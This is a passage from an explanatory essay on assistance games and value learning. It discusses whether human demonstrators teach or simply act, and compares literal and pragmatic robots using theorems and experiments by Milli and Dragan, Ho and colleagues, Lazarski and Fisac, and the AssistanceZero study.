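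Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. This guarantee requires that the players' actions don't affect the sequence of preferences. Both algorithms run in polynomial time. If the players agree beforehand on how the human will announce a change of policy, they learn faster, but the guarantee is still 63 percent.

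No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof uses games in which the human's actions affect only what the assistant learns. If she has k actions, the assistant can give at most k different replies, and the best pair of policies uses the k replies that together satisfy the most preferences. Choosing these replies is the maximum coverage problem, and computer scientists have known since 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

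The hardness result and the guarantee both concern the worst case. In the office game, the guaranteed 63 percent of the best pair's 69.27 is about 43.8, less than the 51.5 available with a robot that ignores the human.

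## What should imitation learning and value learning assume about people?

Theorem 3 concerns what a human should do, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect experienced users of apprenticeship systems to give demonstrations that teach quickly rather than ones that earn the most reward. They advise designers to plan for this. Wrong assumptions about users are well known to expose software bugs, and they cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses.

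The theorem shows that users have a reason to teach. Whether they do teach is an empirical question, and the answer matters more for some learning methods than for others.

### What the learner makes of a detour

If someone walks back and forth over a lawn to show a robot that the grass is allowed, a robot that uses behavioural cloning, which copies actions, will learn to walk back and forth over lawns. Osa and colleagues warn that recorded demonstrations contain unnecessary motions that the learner shouldn't imitate. Detours made to teach are probably harder to remove than ordinary fumbles, because the demonstrator makes them on purpose and may make the same one every time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that a pause or repetition in a communicative demonstration takes on special meaning when actor and observer both understand that the actor wants to convey something, but plain cloning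 doesn't account for this understanding.

A robot that infers a reward function doesn't have to repeat the detour, but it has to work out why the human took it. Milli and Dragan give an example in which the robot knows that the pavement is always allowed and has to learn whether the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, both routes are equally good. A literal human then picks one at random, while a teaching human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both kinds of human take the pavement.

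Say the robot starts at 50 percent and sees the human take the pavement. If it assumes DBE, the probability that the grass is allowed falls to

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

If the robot assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. If she wasn't teaching, the robot has become certain based on a choice that may have been random. A literal robot watching a teacher makes the opposite mistake and stays unsure about something she has clearly shown.

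Choosing what to assume is fairly easy when the recorded behaviour comes from people who are ignoring the learner. Milli and Dragan name driving as a domain where it makes sense to assume near-optimal behaviour. If a driver keeps to the right on an empty road, a robot that assumes the driver is teaching would wrongly take this as a warning that the left lane is dangerous. The choice is difficult when people demonstrate for a robot, because some may teach and others may simply do the task.

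### Do people teach?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. In their first experiment, 59 online participants moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing the task took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it. The people showing the task did this even though reaching the goal already revealed which one it was.

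The second experiment is closer to the apprenticeship game. Sixty people took part, and the researchers dropped two for missing data. Reaching the goal earned 10 points in each round. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe. One group played only for their own points, at two cents per point. The other group also earned points from their own play, but knew that another person would watch them, then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

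People who played only for themselves took efficient routes. Those who taught visited more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards more accurately from the teaching routes. This matches the office game, where a literal robot also benefits when the human teaches.

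However, participants lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles. They spent time on teaching but gave up no reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would give up reward to teach, as Theorem 3 implies they should. The participants also knew that another person was learning from them.

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot of their cooking task with a virtual robot. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, played once with a pragmatic robot and once with a literal one at each difficulty level, from two possible recipes to five. Over all levels, the pragmatic robot's advantage in making the right recipe was marginally significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but no better with fewer. Ten of the twelve people preferred the pragmatic robot.

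The five-recipe result rests on only twelve attempts per robot. The experimenters also told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would watch them do the task, so we can't tell from the pilot what people do without such a hint. Still, many participants reported that they behaved similarly with both. One said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If that is typical, some people teach even when they know the robot doesn't expect it.

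### Which wrong assumption is safer?

A designer who can't tell whether users will teach has to risk one mistake or the other. Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds in any game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Write U(human, robot) for that payoff. Then

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof takes three steps:

- The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't help her.
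- The teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, because that is what her teaching is for.
- The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot can't help her.

So a literal robot with a teaching human never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The second step requires only that the human improve on literal behaviour, so she doesn't have to be a perfect teacher. In Malik and colleagues' cooking simulations, the literal human did slightly better with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, which appears to violate the last inequality. Exact best responses can't produce that order, so the gap is probably due to chance.

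The block-building game gives the ranking some numbers. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the low shape, a literal robot always builds the L, while a pragmatic robot that expects perfect rationality builds the low shape after a block at the side and the L after a block on top. If 20 percent of people really do want the low shape, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
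|---|---|---|
| Teaching human | 100% | 80% |
| Literal human | 60% | 80% |

The literal robot has the better worst case, 80 percent against 60, and the ranking guarantees that its worst case is never lower than the pragmatic robot's. But a designer chooses the robot and not the human, and a better worst case isn't enough to decide which robot to use. The pragmatic robot does 20 points better than the literal one if the human teaches and 20 points worse if she doesn't, so in this game it does better on average when more than half of users teach. The break-even point varies between games.

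### How the two robots did with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the routes from the second experiment by Ho and colleagues, and each robot inferred which of the eight reward functions the person had. The pragmatic robot assumed that a teacher maximises her points plus a bonus for raising the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Its settings were those that best matched the patterns in these same demonstrations.

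As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were playing for themselves than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot outperformed the literal robot when the teachers were simulated and followed the model exactly.

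One reason is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the people told to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of those playing for themselves. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 percent taught and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent and the literal robot's hardly changed.

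That explains only part of the result, because at 90 percent the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must depart from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify. They consider these unknown departures the stronger argument for a literal robot.

A better model of how people act does not necessarily help a robot infer their goals. A model that mixed teaching and literal actions predicted the teachers' routes far better than either model alone, but a pragmatic robot that used it guessed no more accurately. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do, from inverse models, which infer people's goals from what they did. Bayes' rule turns a forward model into an inverse model, but improving the forward model can make the inferences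 worse.

Inferring a person's goal depends only on how much more likely their action is under one goal than under another. A model can predict people better by capturing habits they have whatever their goal, but those habits don't help the robot infer the goal, and the model can still get the comparison between goals wrong.

Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen with a set of nine observations. Suppose three people want goal A, and two of them take the left path and one the middle. Six people want goal B, and two of them take the middle path and four the right. An accurate model puts a third of the B group on the middle path, while a worse model puts two thirds there. A robot that considers A and B equally likely then sees someone on the middle path. With the accurate model, it can't tell which goal she wants, because a third of each group takes that path. With the worse model, it gives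 B a probability of 2/3, which happens to be correct because two of the three people on that path want B.

The less accurate model does better here because its error offsets the robot's mistaken assumption that A and B are equally common, when B is twice as common as A. With the right prior, the accurate model would also have given 2/3. If the prior is correct, no model can do better on average than the true one, but designers have neither the true model nor the true prior. They can test a human model on how well it recovers goals they already know, as well as on how well it predicts actions. Training a model directly to recover goals is harder, because every adjustment changes the comparison with all the other possible goals.

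### Does a pragmatic robot leave people more control?

Despite the literal robot's 80 percent in the block-building game, someone who wants the low shape never gets it. Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan with this objection. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is inaccurate, and that this gives her more influence over the result. In the games they analyse, she can achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. They call such a robot corrigible, meaning that a person can correct it.

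The argument is strongest when the robot's prior is wrong. Milli and Dragan's ranking treats the literal robot as the best response to a literal human, which is true only if the robot's prior is right. Suppose half of users want the low shape, but the robot's prior still gives that shape a probability of 0.2. With literal humans, the literal robot then builds the right shape 50 percent of the time. The pragmatic robot does so 75 percent of the time, because it succeeds with everyone who wants the low shape and half of those who want the L. In this game, the pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot with literal humans whenever more than a third of them want the low shape.

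This control is only useful to someone who knows how to use it. A person who wants the L but happens to start at the side gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot, though they would have got the right one from the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac's proof covers perfectly rational people in action-separable games, and their tests had no human participants. Their work therefore gives a reason to value responsiveness, but no evidence that real users would send the signals a pragmatic robot expects. The results from the grid experiment still count against assuming that they would.

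### Learning what someone wants while helping

An assistant that learns a person's values on the job sees her working and teaching at the same time. For AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of the person and compared the assistants trained with each. Two were reinforcement learning agents that built houses alone as well as they could, which is close to DBE. Three imitated five people, who were recorded building houses in nine solo sessions and nine sessions with help from an experienced player. One of these models learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. The last three added planning to the imitators, which made them better at building.

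None of the eight deliberately teaches. In the formal model, the human's action depends on the state and her goal but not on what the assistant believes. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but that paper's result lets policies depend on the robot's belief too. In practice, their models trained by imitation also used earlier play, so they could have learned any teaching in the recordings. People had a reason to teach in the assisted sessions because the helper couldn't see the plan of the house.

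The recordings show little sign that people played differently when they had an assistant. An imitation model trained only on solo play predicted the assisted sessions almost as well as one trained on assisted sessions, with a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 2.15 against 2.06. Nine sessions of each kind are too few to be sure.

The expert models were poor substitutes for people. After five minutes they had built 96 or 97 percent of the house, while real people had built 42 percent. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired every assistant with every human model, the assistants trained with the expert models did worst. This is evidence against assuming that people act like experts, but for a different reason from Theorem 3. The people in the recordings were slower and less efficient than the expert models, and nothing suggests that this was because they were teaching.

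The imitators with planning were slightly worse than the plain imitators at predicting people's next actions, but here too, training with the less accurate models produced the best assistants. The plain imitators' small errors built up. After 20 minutes, the one trained on all the recordings had finished 71 percent of the house, while people had finished 95 percent.

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the human helper, and with an expert human, without knowing which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them. People have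 to break wrong blocks to finish the house anyway, so they could teach AssistanceZero without sacrificing progress, and it could learn from their corrections without assuming that they meant to teach.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the actions and a second language model playing the user. They contrast this with the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and treats the person as a source of feedback outside the task. The designer's assumptions about people would be built into the simulated user. If real users learn to phrase requests or corrections to help the assistant, but the simulated user never does, the assistant will be poorly prepared for real users.

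Those assumptions can also go out of date. Ho and Griffiths point out that people change their behaviour in response to the system they are using, so an engineer has to think about how users will predict and interpret it. A model that fits new users well may fit them badly a few months later, when they have become the experienced users that the 2016 paper warns about.

Designers can also help people teach robots better. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones, since people must anticipate what a robot will conclude to choose a good demonstration. Their ranking supports this, because a person who learns to teach a literal robot better can only raise the shared payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that jointly optimal policies could help train people to teach.
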